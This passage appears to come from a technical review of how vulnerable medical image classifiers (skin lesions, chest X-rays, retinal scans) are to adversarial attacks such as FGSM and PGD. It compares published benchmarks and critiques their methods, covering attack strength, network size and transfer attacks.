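Some of these findings depend on the images. The same changes added 4 to 9 points on ImageNet but usually only 1 to 3 on the much smaller CIFAR photographs. Earlier researchers had reported that squeeze-and-excitation units reduce robustness on CIFAR-10. Peng and colleagues traced the disagreement to how strongly the units were set to compress channel information. Mild compression helped, but very strong compression hurt. Activation functions with learnable parameters had outperformed fixed ones in some CIFAR tests but did worse on ImageNet. A design rule that can reverse between two sets of everyday photographs may also fail to carry over to X-rays or retinal scans.

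## Accuracy of ordinarily trained networks when the attacker has full access

White-box attacks, in which the attacker has the network's weights, are the most severe test of an architecture. In a 2025 comparison of five ordinarily trained networks on skin lesions, four classified fewer than 1% of the images correctly under PGD. Under FGSM, the accuracies of the same five networks differed by up to 17 percentage points. Some published rankings of architectures use only FGSM.

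### A benchmark on skin lesions

*Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning in Medical Imaging* (Neethunath, Gladston Raj and Pradeepan, 2025) compared ResNet50, MobileNetV2, DenseNet121, EfficientNet-B2 and ConvNeXt. DenseNet121 passes each layer's output to every later layer in the same block. EfficientNet-B2 is a larger version of EfficientNet-B0. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network whose layout is partly based on vision transformers, a newer family of image classifiers.

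The photographs came from the ISIC Archive and show 1,800 benign and 1,497 malignant lesions, so answering "benign" every time would score about 55%. The group trained on 2,637 images and tested on the other 660. It used the same image size (224 × 224), optimiser and learning rate for all five networks, and trained each for 50 passes through the training images. Using equal settings removes some of the differences that complicated Su and colleagues' comparison of ready-made networks, though a learning rate that suits one architecture may not suit another. The group trained each network only once.

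Every attack had a budget of 4/255, and PGD took 20 steps of 2/255. A third test, which the paper calls AutoAttack, contained only two of the four standard attacks: the self-adjusting version of PGD with cross-entropy loss, and Square Attack. One of the missing attacks uses a loss that cannot work with only two classes. The other, FAB, can work with two classes, but the group left it out too. The full set could only have lowered the accuracies further.

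The table below compares the benchmark with three smaller studies. The retinal results come from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Deep Diagnostic Models by Adversarial Attack* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021). *Vulnerability Analysis of Chest X-Ray Image Classification Against Adversarial Attacks* (Asgari Taghanaki, Das and Hamarneh, 2018) tested two large networks on chest X-rays labelled "disease" or "no finding". The Xception results, on pneumonia X-rays, come from *Deteksi dan Pemulihan Serangan Adversarial* (Christian, Tan and Winardo, 2025). The one-step attack is FGSM, except on the retinal images, where it is a single PGD step from a random starting point. The multi-step attack is always PGD.

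| Network | Images | Budget (steps out of 255) | Before attack | After one-step attack | After attack with several steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Skin lesions | 4 | 88.94% | 65.00% | 0.91% |
| DenseNet121 | Skin lesions | 4 | 89.55% | 47.88% | 0.45% |
| MobileNetV2 | Skin lesions | 4 | 85.15% | 55.91% | 0.30% |
| EfficientNet-B2 | Skin lesions | 4 | 88.03% | 56.36% | 0.00% |
| ConvNeXt | Skin lesions | 4 | 87.73% | 61.67% | 15.15% |
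| Inception v3 | Retinal photographs | 2 | 89.0% | 19.0% | – |
| Inception v3 | Retinal photographs | 4 | 89.0% | – | 0.0% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | Chest X-rays (any disease) | No fixed limit | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| NASNet-Large | Chest X-rays (any disease) | No fixed limit | 73% | 0% | 0% |
| Xception | Chest X-rays (pneumonia) | 2.6 | 93% | 80.4% | – |
| Xception | Chest X-rays (pneumonia) | 7.7 | 93% | 65.7% | – |
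| Xception | Chest X-rays (pneumonia) | 12.8 | 93% | 54.2% | – |

Under PGD, ResNet50 labelled six of the 660 skin images correctly, DenseNet121 labelled three, MobileNetV2 two and EfficientNet-B2 none. Under the reduced AutoAttack, DenseNet121 labelled two correctly and the other three networks none. With only two classes, a network that gets every image wrong labels every malignant lesion benign and every benign one malignant. The dishonest dermatologist, who needs benign moles labelled malignant, would therefore succeed as reliably as someone trying to hide a melanoma.

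These accuracies conflict with the paper's description of its ROC curves, which plot the share of cancers each network detected against its rate of false alarms at every decision threshold. Neethunath and colleagues wrote that the curves under attack often approach the diagonal, where random guessing would fall. But a network that mislabels every image does far worse than guessing, and its curve would run along the bottom and right-hand edges of the plot. The curves and the accuracies may come from different versions of the attack.

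### Why FGSM shows gaps that PGD closes

Suppose that the true robust accuracy of a network at some budget is the share of images that it labels correctly and that no permitted change can flip. A real attack does not find every change that would work, so

accuracy under attack = true robust accuracy + share of images the attack could have flipped but missed

On the skin lesions, the reduced AutoAttack flipped every image that ResNet50 had classified correctly, so the network's true robust accuracy at this perturbation budget is zero. A better attack than FGSM could also flip every image that MobileNetV2 had right. ResNet50's 65.00% accuracy under FGSM and MobileNetV2's 55.91% therefore consist entirely of images that FGSM missed, and the nine-point gap measures only how much more often FGSM failed on ResNet50.

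FGSM misses so many images because it trusts the gradient at the starting point for the whole distance. Suppose that the true class leads the other class by a score of 1, and that moving every pixel by t brightness levels in the direction FGSM chooses changes the lead to

1 − 1.2t + 0.3t²

After a change of two levels, the lead is −0.2 and the network gives the wrong label. After four levels, the lead is back to 1. With a budget of 4/255, FGSM moves four levels in a single step and fails. PGD, with the benchmark's step size of 2/255, first moves two levels, where the label is already wrong, and can compute a new gradient there. This network is no harder to fool than one whose lead falls in a straight line to −0.2, but it looks more robust under FGSM because its lead follows a curve.

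This is also why the skin networks ranked differently under the two attacks. Under FGSM, ResNet50 came first, ConvNeXt second and DenseNet121 last. Under PGD, ConvNeXt came first by a wide margin, and DenseNet121 was level with the rest. A hospital choosing between ResNet50 and ConvNeXt by their FGSM scores would have picked ResNet50, which PGD defeated almost completely.

FGSM remains popular partly because it is simple. *Towards More Robust and Scalable Deep Learning Systems for Medical Image Analysis* (Yenumala, Zhang and Lo) used it as the only attack on ResNet50, MobileNetV2 and DenseNet121 across four medical datasets, describing it as fast, effective and the easiest for an adversary to implement. But PGD is barely harder to program, and an attacker who has the weights has little reason to stop after FGSM's single step.

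PGD scores near zero can hide differences between networks too. If a typical image needs a change of 0.5/255 to fool one network and 1.5/255 to fool another, a budget of 4/255 still reduces the accuracy of both to zero. Su and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring the smallest successful change for each network. Smaller budgets might have revealed a difference between ResNet50 and MobileNetV2 on the skin lesions, though it would offer little protection against an attacker who can alter pixels by 4/255 unnoticed.

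An attack labeled PGD may also be weak. Rodriguez and colleagues' ResNet-50 kept 61.1% accuracy on chest X-rays under PGD with a nominal budget of 10, and their shallower ResNets kept up to 82.1%. If that budget is on the 0–255 pixel scale, it is two and a half times the budget that left ResNet50 with 0.91% accuracy on skin lesions. The type of image might explain part of the difference, but the number and size of the attack's steps could matter just as much.

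### ConvNeXt under PGD

ConvNeXt is the one exception among the skin networks. It labelled 100 of the 660 images correctly under PGD and 84 under the reduced AutoAttack. Its lead over the other four networks is far too large to be due to chance within this test set. Even so, the reduced AutoAttack made ConvNeXt mislabel about 85% of the images it had labelled correctly before the attack.

Some of the 84 surviving images may be failures of the attack. Both PGD and the self-adjusting attack in the benchmark rely on the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient can vanish, as Croce and Hein found, when a network is very confident. With two classes, if m is the lead of the true class over the other, the slope of this loss is

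−1/(1 + eᵐ)

or about two billionths at m = 20. Square Attack offers some protection against the problem, but random search usually finds fewer successful changes than a working gradient does. A simple check would be to run PGD on m itself, whose gradient does not shrink as the network becomes more confident. Without it, ConvNeXt's 12.73% is best read as an upper limit.

If ConvNeXt's advantage is real, the benchmark does not show what causes it, because ConvNeXt differs from ResNet50 in filter size, activation function, normalisation and order of layers. Neethunath and colleagues attribute the advantage to ConvNeXt's large filters and transformer-style blocks, mainly because the gap between ConvNeXt and the other networks widened after adversarial training.

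### Conflicting results for MobileNet

Studies disagree about whether MobileNet is more or less robust than other networks. In *Evaluation of the impact of physical adversarial attacks on deep learning models*, de Aguiar, Marcomini and colleagues (2022) compared MobileNetV2 with DenseNet201, ResNet-50V2, NASNet and VGG16 on X-rays of COVID-19 patients. All five lost accuracy under FGSM. MobileNetV2 lost the most, dropping from 98.61% to 67.73%, and VGG16 lost the least. A 2024 preprint, *The Robustness of Deep Learning Models to Adversarial Attacks*, reports that on ChestX-ray8, an earlier version of the ChestX-ray14 dataset, MobileNet was consistently more robust than ResNet-152 and the other convolutional networks under attacks that included FGSM and AutoAttack.

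The two findings do not strictly contradict each other. Besides MobileNet, the abstracts share only the ResNet family, and one names ResNet-50V2 while the other names the much deeper ResNet-152. MobileNet could be more fragile than VGG16 and ResNet-50V2 but still more robust than ResNet-152. The tasks also differ. The COVID-19 classifiers scored around 99% before the attack, while ChestX-ray8 belongs to a much harder collection. Asgari Taghanaki's group reached only 70% to 73% on its successor, even with just two classes. Neither abstract gives a perturbation budget, so one of the networks may have faced a larger change.

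MobileNetV2 placed nearer the middle in the skin-lesion benchmark, ranking fourth of five by accuracy after FGSM and third by percentage points lost. It lost 29.2 points, compared with 23.9 for ResNet50, 26.1 for ConvNeXt, 31.7 for EfficientNet-B2 and 41.7 for DenseNet121. It lost a similar amount, 30.9 points, on COVID-19 X-rays, where it was the most affected network. Its rank differed mainly because the networks it was compared with performed differently. For example, DenseNet201 held up better than MobileNetV2 on the X-rays, whereas DenseNet121 did much worse than MobileNetV2 on skin lesions.

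Researchers have also used MobileNet's sparsity to explain opposite results. The 2024 preprint attributes the network's robustness to its sparser parameters, while Neethunath and colleagues suggest that its depthwise separable convolutions create "sparse and fragile feature dependencies" that an attack can easily disrupt. Neither tested the effect of the depthwise filters in isolation. Peng and colleagues did, in adversarially trained ResNets on everyday photographs, and found no measurable effect when the networks were the same size. ConvNeXt also counts against the fragility explanation, because it uses depthwise filters and was the most robust network in the benchmark.

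The preprint's AutoAttack result deserves the most attention, because a lead under AutoAttack would be harder to dismiss than one under FGSM. Such a lead would also be surprising at a budget near 4/255, where half of AutoAttack was enough to reduce MobileNetV2's accuracy on skin images to zero. One possible explanation is that the preprint used a much smaller budget. Another is that the result may depend on how the researchers simplified the labels, since an X-ray in ChestX-ray8 can show several findings at once but AutoAttack assumes that each image has exactly one correct label. Until someone repeats the test with a stated budget and reports accuracy for each attack, the skin-lesion result is the better guide to MobileNet's robustness.

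### Inception from 2018 to 2021

Inception was an early target because many medical classifiers used it. Paschali and colleagues tested it on skin lesions in 2018, according to a review by Xu and colleagues. The same year, Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues attacked Inception-ResNet-v2 and NASNet-Large, an architecture found by automated search. They trained both from scratch on ChestX-ray14 and tested them on 200 X-rays, 93 with some disease and 107 with none.

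The group used five gradient-based attacks, including FGSM and PGD. All five reduced Inception-ResNet-v2's accuracy to 0%, and four did the same to NASNet-Large, which kept 1% under the fifth. With no fixed budget, each attack increased the change until the label flipped, then looked for the smallest change that worked. This explains why FGSM reached 0% here but left accuracy at 48% to 65% on the skin lesions. In the earlier example of the curved lead, an FGSM attack that tried every distance along its chosen direction would have succeeded at two brightness levels.

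An accuracy of 0% under such a search is little help in judging which network is harder to fool. That comparison requires the size of the changes to the images, which the paper does not tabulate. The results do show that neither Inception's branches nor residual connections prevent a gradient attack from succeeding.

Asgari Taghanaki's group also replaced max pooling with average pooling, which they suspected would be more robust because it uses every value in a neighbourhood instead of one. Under local search, an attack that uses only the classifier's output scores to find influential pixels, average pooling raised NASNet-Large's accuracy from 32% to 72%, as high as without any attack. Under the five gradient attacks, average pooling made no difference, and accuracy was 0% in every case. Testing with local search alone would therefore have made average pooling look like a solution.

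Xu and colleagues tested the plain Inception v3 at fixed budgets on grading diabetic retinopathy in Messidor, a public set of retinal photographs. One step of PGD at 2/255 cut its accuracy from 89.0% to 19.0%, and four steps at 4/255 cut it to zero. The fooling rates were 71.5% and 90.5%, respectively. The second rate is higher than the network's clean accuracy because the attack changed the predicted label of every correctly classified image and of some that were already misclassified.

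The one-step result looks much worse than any FGSM result in the skin-lesion benchmark, although the budget was half as large. This is weak evidence that Inception v3 is more fragile than ResNet50, because an attention-based classifier in the same study also lost far more accuracy than the benchmark's networks, falling from 87.5% to 10.8% on melanoma photographs under the same one-step attack. Something else in the set-up, such as the training or the way the images were prepared, probably accounts for much of the difference. Image size alone is unlikely to explain it, since Inception v3 received images of 299 × 299 pixels, and by Simon-Gabriel's estimate that would raise the effect of an attack by only about a third compared with 224 × 224.

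Xu's group also tried an attack that needs access to the classifier only during preparation. They trained a second network to produce a tailored change for any image in a single pass. Inception v3's accuracy on the validation images was 29.5% with a limit of 7 on the size of the change and 23.0% with a limit of 11. Assuming these limits are also out of 255, PGD did more damage at 4/255 than the second network did at 11/255, so the method of attack can matter more than a nearly threefold difference in the limit.

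### The single result for Xception

There is very little evidence on Xception. The only white-box result on medical images discussed here comes from Christian and colleagues, who fine-tuned the network to detect pneumonia and tested it on 624 chest X-rays. They attacked it only with FGSM, at three perturbation budgets. They did not test a second architecture, so their results cannot be used to rank Xception against other networks.

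Xception's accuracy fell from 93% to 80.4% at an attack budget of 0.01, 65.7% at 0.03 and 54.2% at 0.05. Pixel values ran from 0 to 1, so these budgets equal 2.6, 7.7 and 12.8 steps out of 255. Since 390 of the 624 test images showed pneumonia, always answering "pneumonia" would have scored 62.5%. Xception did only slightly better than that at a budget of 0.03, and worse at 0.05.

The paper's plots cast doubt on the stated budgets. Even at the largest budget, no pixel should change by more than 0.05, yet a histogram shows changes of up to about 0.40. If the histogram is right, the attack changed some pixels by much more than the stated limit, and Xception was more robust than the accuracies suggest. If the histogram uses a different scale, the stated budgets may still be correct. Either way, the three accuracies are a weak basis for comparison with other networks.

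Xception's accuracy was 80.4% at 2.6/255, and Inception v3's was 19.0% at 2/255. The gap could come entirely from the tasks, because one network was separating pneumonia from healthy lungs and the other was grading retinal disease. Under PGD, Inception v3, ResNet50 and MobileNetV2 all fell below 1% at 4/255. These results are a better indication of how Xception would do under PGD, because the three networks together contain most of the ideas in its design. There is no evidence that combining those ideas would change the outcome, but none of these studies ran PGD on Xception.

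### Two preprints from 2026

More recent comparisons cover more attacks but do not establish a clear ranking of the architectures. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Chest X-Ray Classification* (2026) compares models for tuberculosis screening, including ResNet50, DenseNet121, MobileNet v3 and two vision transformers. Its white-box tests used FGSM and three 20-step iterative attacks, including PGD. The preprint reports substantial losses in accuracy for both convolutional networks and transformers.

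Three features of its design complicate comparison with the skin-lesion benchmark. The researchers froze all but the last three layers of each network during fine-tuning, so most of the weights were still the public ImageNet ones, which an attacker could have downloaded without access to the hospital's classifier. The classes in the larger of the two datasets were also very uneven. COVID-19 patients accounted for 65,681 of its 76,330 X-rays, so a program that labelled every image "COVID-19" would be 86% accurate. Finally, the researchers normalised their images, so the budget of 0.02 could be 5.1/255, or about 1.3/255 if it applies to pixels already divided by a standard deviation of 0.25.

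An even larger study, *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), tested seven networks, including ResNet-50 and Inception v3, against seven attacks at five budgets on four medical datasets. Averaged over all the networks, FGSM had a white-box success rate of 91.5%, and the iterative attacks on single networks reached at least 97.7%. These figures seem to confirm the pattern in the skin-lesion benchmark, though the gap between weak and strong attacks is much smaller.

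However, the researchers loaded the ImageNet weights and attacked the networks without fine-tuning them on medical images. A network that has never learned to recognise skin diseases will get most of them wrong even without an attack. If its new final layer has seven outputs and random weights, it will be wrong about 86% of the time on average. The preprint defines success as the share of images misclassified after the attack, which would count all of these errors as successes.

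The results fit that explanation. As the budget grew sixteenfold, from 2/255 to 32/255, the white-box success rate for the convolutional networks stayed between 93.1% and 94.1%. The preprint takes this as evidence that success has little to do with the size of the change. But size clearly matters in a working classifier such as Xception, where accuracy under FGSM fell by 26 points as the budget rose fivefold. A flat success rate would be expected if most of the images were already misclassified before the attack, and the rates would then be little help in judging how well ResNet-50 or Inception v3 would resist an attack after fine-tuning.

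## Network size and depth

ResNet-50 has about 26 million weights and was designed for 1,000 categories of everyday photographs, while a pneumonia classifier only has to tell two kinds of X-ray apart. Some researchers think this mismatch makes large networks fragile on medical images. Rodriguez and colleagues advised medical practitioners to choose the smallest network that performs adequately if they cannot defend the classifier. In their experiments, a five-layer network withstood attacks that defeated ResNet-50, but the results give little reason to think its small size was the cause.

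### Why large networks might have sharp loss surfaces

The argument about size goes back to *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* by Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019). They fine-tuned ResNet-50 for two-class tasks on retinal photographs, chest X-rays and skin lesions. At a perturbation budget of 1/255, PGD cut accuracy to 0% on the retinal photographs (from 91.0%) and X-rays (from 94.0%), and to 0.4% on the skin lesions (from 87.6%). By contrast, they noted, targeted attacks on everyday photographs often need more than 8/255.

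That contrast is too strong, because the figure for photographs comes from attacks that had to produce one particular label out of many, while any wrong label counted as a success on the medical images. In Su and colleagues' comparison, a change of about 2.8/255 was typically enough to fool NASNet, even when the target label was chosen at random.

Ma's group suggested two reasons why medical classifiers are fragile. The first is that biological textures draw the network's attention to large areas unrelated to the diagnosis. The second, which they considered more important, is that ResNet-50 is overparameterised, meaning it has more weights than the task requires. When they averaged the feature maps at a middle layer, medical images produced simple patterns and photographs produced complex shapes. They reasoned that learning simple patterns does not require such a large network.

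They then plotted the loss around individual images. Each point on the plot corresponds to an altered image

x′ = x + ε₁g + ε₂g⊥

where g is the direction of the network's own input gradient and g⊥ is a direction computed from separately trained networks. Both ε₁ and ε₂ ran from 0 to 8/255. The loss rose steeply around medical images and stayed fairly flat around photographs. Ma's group called the steep surfaces sharp and blamed the size of the network.

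Every medical classifier in the study was a ResNet-50, so the plots cannot show that network size is the cause. Showing that would require training a smaller network on the same images. Another of the group's results is weak evidence against the explanation. If large networks are fragile because medical tasks are too simple for them, a harder task should make them less fragile. But when the group increased the number of X-ray classes from two to four, accuracy under FGSM at 0.3/255 fell from 16.3% to 3.0%. The evidence is weak because extra classes also give an attack more wrong labels to reach.

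The height of a loss surface also depends on how confident the network is. With two classes, the loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m is the true class's score minus the other class's score. If an attack lowers m from 2 to −2, the loss rises from 0.13 to 2.13. In a network whose scores are all ten times as large, the same attack lowers m from 20 to −20, and the loss rises from almost 0 to 20. The second surface looks much sharper, but both networks change their label at the same point.

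Ma's group cited Mądry and colleagues for the link between size and sharpness, but Mądry's experiments on network size found nearly the opposite. Accuracy under one-step attacks improved as ordinarily trained networks grew. Later medical papers have still repeated the claim made by Ma's group. *Adversarially Robust Medical Classification via Attentive Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) also credits it to Mądry's group, and Ashraf, Siddiqi and Farooq (2024), in *Auto encoder-based defense mechanism against popular adversarial attacks in deep learning*, cite Ma's group for the idea that excess parameters could greatly reduce accuracy.

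The images may explain the sharp surfaces better. *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization* (2024) measures the "label sharpness" of a dataset, which is high when similar images can have different labels. Medical datasets typically had higher label sharpness than sets of photographs, and attacks typically raised the loss more in networks trained on datasets with high label sharpness. A network that must give different labels to two similar images has to change its output over a short distance, however many weights it has.

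### Five layers against fifty

Rodriguez and colleagues compared ResNets of 8, 20, 32 and 50 layers with a plain five-layer network called CBR-LargeT. According to Rodriguez's 2023 dissertation, *Toward Security and Privacy Enhanced Deep Neural Networks*, the team made the smaller ResNets by removing layers from a public ResNet-50.

Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Transfusion*, designed CBR-LargeT to test whether medical tasks need large networks. Each of its five convolutional layers uses 7 × 7 filters and ends in max pooling. The first layer has 32 filters, and the number doubles at each subsequent layer. When both networks started from random weights, CBR-LargeT had an area under the ROC curve of 96.2% on retinal photographs, compared with 96.4% for ResNet-50. On this measure, a perfect classifier would score 100% and random guessing would score 50%.

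Rodriguez and colleagues also started from random weights, although most medical classifiers start from weights pretrained on ImageNet. They trained each network ten times, on different random splits of 5,863 chest X-rays (pneumonia or normal), about 17,800 skin photographs (melanoma or not) and 84,495 retinal scans (four classes). They then attacked about 150 test images per class with FGSM and with 20 steps of PGD.

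The paper gives the attack budgets without units, and the largest are too big for the group's pixel scale of 0 to 1. They are almost certainly multiples of 1/255, since the group wrote its adversarial training budgets as 3/255, 1/255 and 10/255. The table below shows average accuracies with the attack budgets interpreted this way.

| Images | Attack | Five-layer network | ResNet-8 | ResNet-20 | ResNet-32 | ResNet-50 |
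|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | None | 96.43% | 97.43% | 97.46% | 97.41% | 96.90% |
| | FGSM, 1/255 | 88.83% | 24.63% | 15.13% | 5.77% | 9.37% |
| | PGD, 1/255 | 88.37% | 15.07% | 7.10% | 0.43% | 0.83% |
| Skin lesions | None | 96.40% | 95.53% | 95.03% | 95.07% | 95.20% |
| | FGSM, 0.1/255 | 92.80% | 66.30% | 49.37% | 53.23% | 49.10% |
| | PGD, 0.1/255 | 92.63% | 53.30% | 38.17% | 41.83% | 43.63% |
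| Retinal scans | None | 96.30% | 95.53% | 95.03% | 95.07% | 95.20% |
| | FGSM, 2/255 | 88.58% | 63.85% | 63.00% | 67.88% | 68.65% |
| | PGD, 2/255 | 78.35% | 55.85% | 35.23% | 37.98% | 36.13% |

The group concluded that less complex networks are more robust. It therefore recommended comparing the candidate networks on unaltered images and choosing the least complex of those that perform about equally well.

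These budgets are not typical, because the group chose the one for each dataset that gave the largest gap between the most and least robust networks. On skin lesions, that budget is so small that saving the attacked image as an ordinary 8-bit file would erase the attack. The dissertation labels the same results 0.2/255, which is still less than half the step between 8-bit pixel values. An attack at 1/255 could survive saving. At that budget, the paper's comparison with adversarially trained networks implies that all four ordinary ResNets scored below 10% on skin lesions.

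The table probably also contains a copying error. Each of the four ResNets has the same clean accuracy on skin lesions as on retinal scans, to two decimal places, although the standard deviations differ. One set of accuracies is likely to be wrong, so the networks may not have performed equally well on both kinds of image before the attack.

### Layers, weights and filters

Most of the gap in the table is between the five-layer network and the ResNets. Under PGD on chest X-rays, accuracy falls 73.3 points from the five-layer network to ResNet-8, and another 14.2 from ResNet-8 to ResNet-50. On skin lesions, the two drops are 39.3 and 9.7 points. They are similar only on retinal scans, at 22.5 and 19.7 points.

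Among the ResNets, accuracy under attack does not fall consistently with depth. ResNet-8 is the most accurate under PGD on all three datasets, but its lead over ResNet-50 on skin lesions is smaller than the standard deviation of either network's ten results. From 20 layers upwards, accuracy under PGD on skin lesions rises with depth, from 38.17% to 43.63%. On retinal scans, ResNet-50 beats ResNet-8 by almost five percentage points under FGSM, while under PGD the entire drop in accuracy occurs between ResNet-8 and ResNet-20. On chest X-rays, accuracy under PGD falls more steadily with depth, though ResNet-32 and ResNet-50 are about level.

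"Smallest" is also ambiguous, because it can mean the fewest layers or the fewest weights. The five-layer network has the fewest layers, but its large filters give it 8.5 million weights. ResNet-8 has room for two of ResNet-50's three-layer blocks, plus a first and a last layer. If Rodriguez's group left the blocks unchanged, ResNet-8 has between about 0.15 million and 8.0 million weights, depending on which two blocks remained. A hospital that followed the recommendation by counting weights would then have chosen ResNet-8, which had only 15.07% accuracy on the attacked X-rays.

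The five-layer network also differs from the ResNets in other ways. It uses 7 × 7 filters throughout, whereas ResNet-50 uses them only in its first layer. It applies max pooling after every convolution and has no residual connections. One or more of these differences could explain its lead. Filter size is perhaps the most interesting candidate, because Neethunath and colleagues attributed part of ConvNeXt's advantage on skin lesions to its large filters, but neither study tested filter size separately.

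Rodriguez's group could have tested the effect of size more cleanly by including the smaller networks that Raghu's group had built from the same kind of layer. Two of these, with 2.1 million and 1.1 million weights, scored almost as well as CBR-LargeT on retinal photographs. If small size protects a network, they should withstand attacks even better than CBR-LargeT.

### Could the attacks have failed on the five-layer network?

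Gradient masking could also explain the five-layer network's lead. On chest X-rays, 20 steps of PGD reduced accuracy to 88.37%, barely below the 88.83% left by FGSM's single step. That would be normal if the loss rises almost linearly over such a small perturbation, but it could also mean that the gradients both attacks use are a poor guide to raising the loss.

One common form of masking, in which an overconfident network leaves PGD no gradient to follow, is unlikely here, because Rodriguez's group aimed each attack at the class that the network considered least likely. With two classes, the attack then lowers log(1 + eᵐ), where m is again the lead of the true class. The slope of this function is

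1 / (1 + e⁻ᵐ)

which is close to 1 when m is large, so a confident network still gives the attack a usable gradient. On retinal scans, PGD also lowered the five-layer network's accuracy by ten points more than FGSM did, which suggests that its gradients carry useful information.

With four classes, however, the least likely label may be the hardest to reach. An attack that accepted any wrong label would probably have done more damage on the retinal scans and might have changed the ranking. The group did not run AutoAttack, whose Square Attack needs no gradients, or try images altered to fool a different network. Either test could have revealed masking. The five-layer network's advantage at 1/255 may well be real, but its 88.37% is an upper limit on its true robust accuracy.

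### The same ResNets after adversarial training

The group also adversarially trained the four ResNets, but not the five-layer network. The next table shows Rodriguez and colleagues' results under PGD, again with perturbation budgets in units of 1/255.

| Images | Test budget | Measure | ResNet-8 | ResNet-20 | ResNet-32 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 10 | Clean accuracy | 94.01% | 88.27% | 84.92% | 89.90% |
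| | | Under PGD | 82.14% | 74.05% | 72.96% | 61.11% |
| Skin lesions | 1 | Clean accuracy | 88.14% | 89.56% | 88.02% | 89.64% |
| | | Under PGD | 82.37% | 74.49% | 80.01% | 74.92% |
| Retinal scans | 4 | Clean accuracy | 78.12% | 71.01% | 62.77% | 88.67% |
| | | Under PGD | 47.28% | 62.56% | 57.06% | 67.95% |

The high accuracies on chest X-rays at 10/255 result from adversarial training, not from a weak PGD attack. The paper reports that adversarially trained networks were more than 60 points more accurate at that budget than their ordinarily trained counterparts. The five-layer network reached its 88.37% at a tenth of that budget.

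The most robust depth depends on the dataset. ResNet-8 was the most robust on X-rays and skin lesions, but the least robust on retinal scans, where ResNet-50 led it by more than 20 points. Rodriguez's group suggested that the network with the highest clean accuracy will usually be the most robust, and that when clean accuracies are similar, the simplest network will be. The most robust network on each dataset fits this rule, but the rankings below it do not. On X-rays, ResNet-50 had the second-highest clean accuracy but the lowest accuracy under attack, and the same was true of ResNet-8 on retinal scans.

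These results also undermine the group's explanation of why small networks resist attacks. The group drew saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect a network's output. With ordinary training, the five-layer network's maps concentrated on the relevant anatomy, while those of ResNet-50 were scattered. After adversarial training, ResNet-50 had more concentrated maps than ResNet-8, yet ResNet-8 was more robust on two of the three datasets.

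The group's other explanation was that large networks have more complicated boundaries between classes, which leaves images closer to a boundary. But the group found that adversarial training made the boundaries more complicated and the networks more robust. It had drawn the boundaries on two-dimensional projections of each network's output, which can distort distances and are therefore a poor guide to how much a pixel would have to change for an image to cross a boundary.

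### Size in other experiments

On photographs, larger networks generally benefit more from adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues repeatedly doubled the size of a simple network for handwritten digits and made a CIFAR-10 ResNet ten times wider, and in both cases the larger networks fitted the attacked images better. Very small digit classifiers could learn the task from unaltered images, but when trained against PGD they gave every image the same label. Mądry's group explained that a robust network must correctly classify the whole region around each image, which requires a more complicated boundary than separating the images alone. *Parametric Noise Injection* (2018) also found that robustness rose with capacity in adversarially trained ResNets of 20 to 56 layers.

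The evidence on ordinary training is less consistent. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) varied the size of an ImageNet network from half to twice the normal scale. Robustness generally rose with size after adversarial training, but a middle size did best after ordinary training. The effect of size can also depend on the attack. In *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019), wider networks resisted gradient-sign attacks better but were more vulnerable to the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for a small change to the image that causes a misclassification. According to the paper, the wide networks appeared robust because their gradients were smaller.

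Shallow, plain networks can also beat ResNets on photographs. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) compared a plain seven-layer network with an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, using several robust training methods. The plain network was more accurate under AutoAttack with every training method, at the unusually large perturbation budget of 24/255. This makes it more plausible that the five-layer network's design gave it a real advantage on medical images, but the comparison does not separate the effects of design and depth.

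In the dissertation, Rodriguez repeated the ordinary-training comparison on CIFAR-10 photographs and on digits. Simpler networks were again more robust on the photographs, whether the task had two, four or ten classes. On the digits, size mostly made no difference. If large networks are fragile because the task is too simple for them, the effect should have been strongest on the digits. The digits are a flawed test, though, because a small change in brightness does little to a white digit on a black background.

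Deeper networks did better in other medical studies. Paschali and colleagues, in *Generalizability vs. Robustness* (2018), found that greater depth seemed to make classifiers more resistant. Ashraf and colleagues describe a 2021 comparison on chest X-rays in which ResNet-50 was less vulnerable than ResNet-18 to attacks including FGSM and PGD. A wide 16-layer ResNet also did well in that comparison, so depth may not have been the reason. None of the studies discussed here repeated the five-layer network's test with stronger attacks.

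The number of weights is a poor predictor of robustness across different designs. *Complexity Matters* (2024) and *From Attack to Defense* (2024) both found that larger or deeper networks tended to be more robust within a family, but that the number of weights did not predict robustness between families. *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) tested networks that label every pixel of a photograph, and found that attacks affected a 1.5 MB network about as much as a 512.6 MB one. In the skin-lesion benchmark, PGD defeated both ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2 almost completely, although MobileNetV2 has less than a sixth as many weights.

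## Attacks that transfer between networks and between images

A hospital can prevent outsiders from making white-box attacks by keeping its classifier's weights private, but this does not stop transfer attacks, which the attacker computes on a surrogate network. In tests on retinal photographs, transfer attacks did the most damage when both networks had started from public ImageNet weights, and they still did heavy damage when the architectures differed.

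An attack can also transfer between images. A universal perturbation is one fixed pattern that causes errors when added to most images, so the attacker computes it once and reuses it.

### Why an attack on one network can fool another

The earlier estimate of how far an attack raises the loss also works for two networks. Let gᵢ be the target's gradient at pixel value i, and sᵢ the surrogate's. FGSM computed on the surrogate changes each pixel value by ε · sign(sᵢ), so the target's loss changes by about

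ΔL ≈ ε Σᵢ gᵢ · sign(sᵢ)

A pixel adds to the loss where the two gradients have the same sign and subtracts from it where they differ. If the signs agree at a fraction a of the pixel values, and agreement is no more common where the gradient is large, then

ΔL ≈ (2a − 1) · ε Σᵢ |gᵢ|

White-box FGSM would raise the loss by ε Σᵢ |gᵢ|. The gradients of two unrelated networks would have the same sign in half of their components, so the effects of a transferred attack would cancel. If the signs match in 60% of components, the transferred attack has a fifth of the white-box effect, and the attacker needs an ε about five times as large to raise the loss by the same amount.

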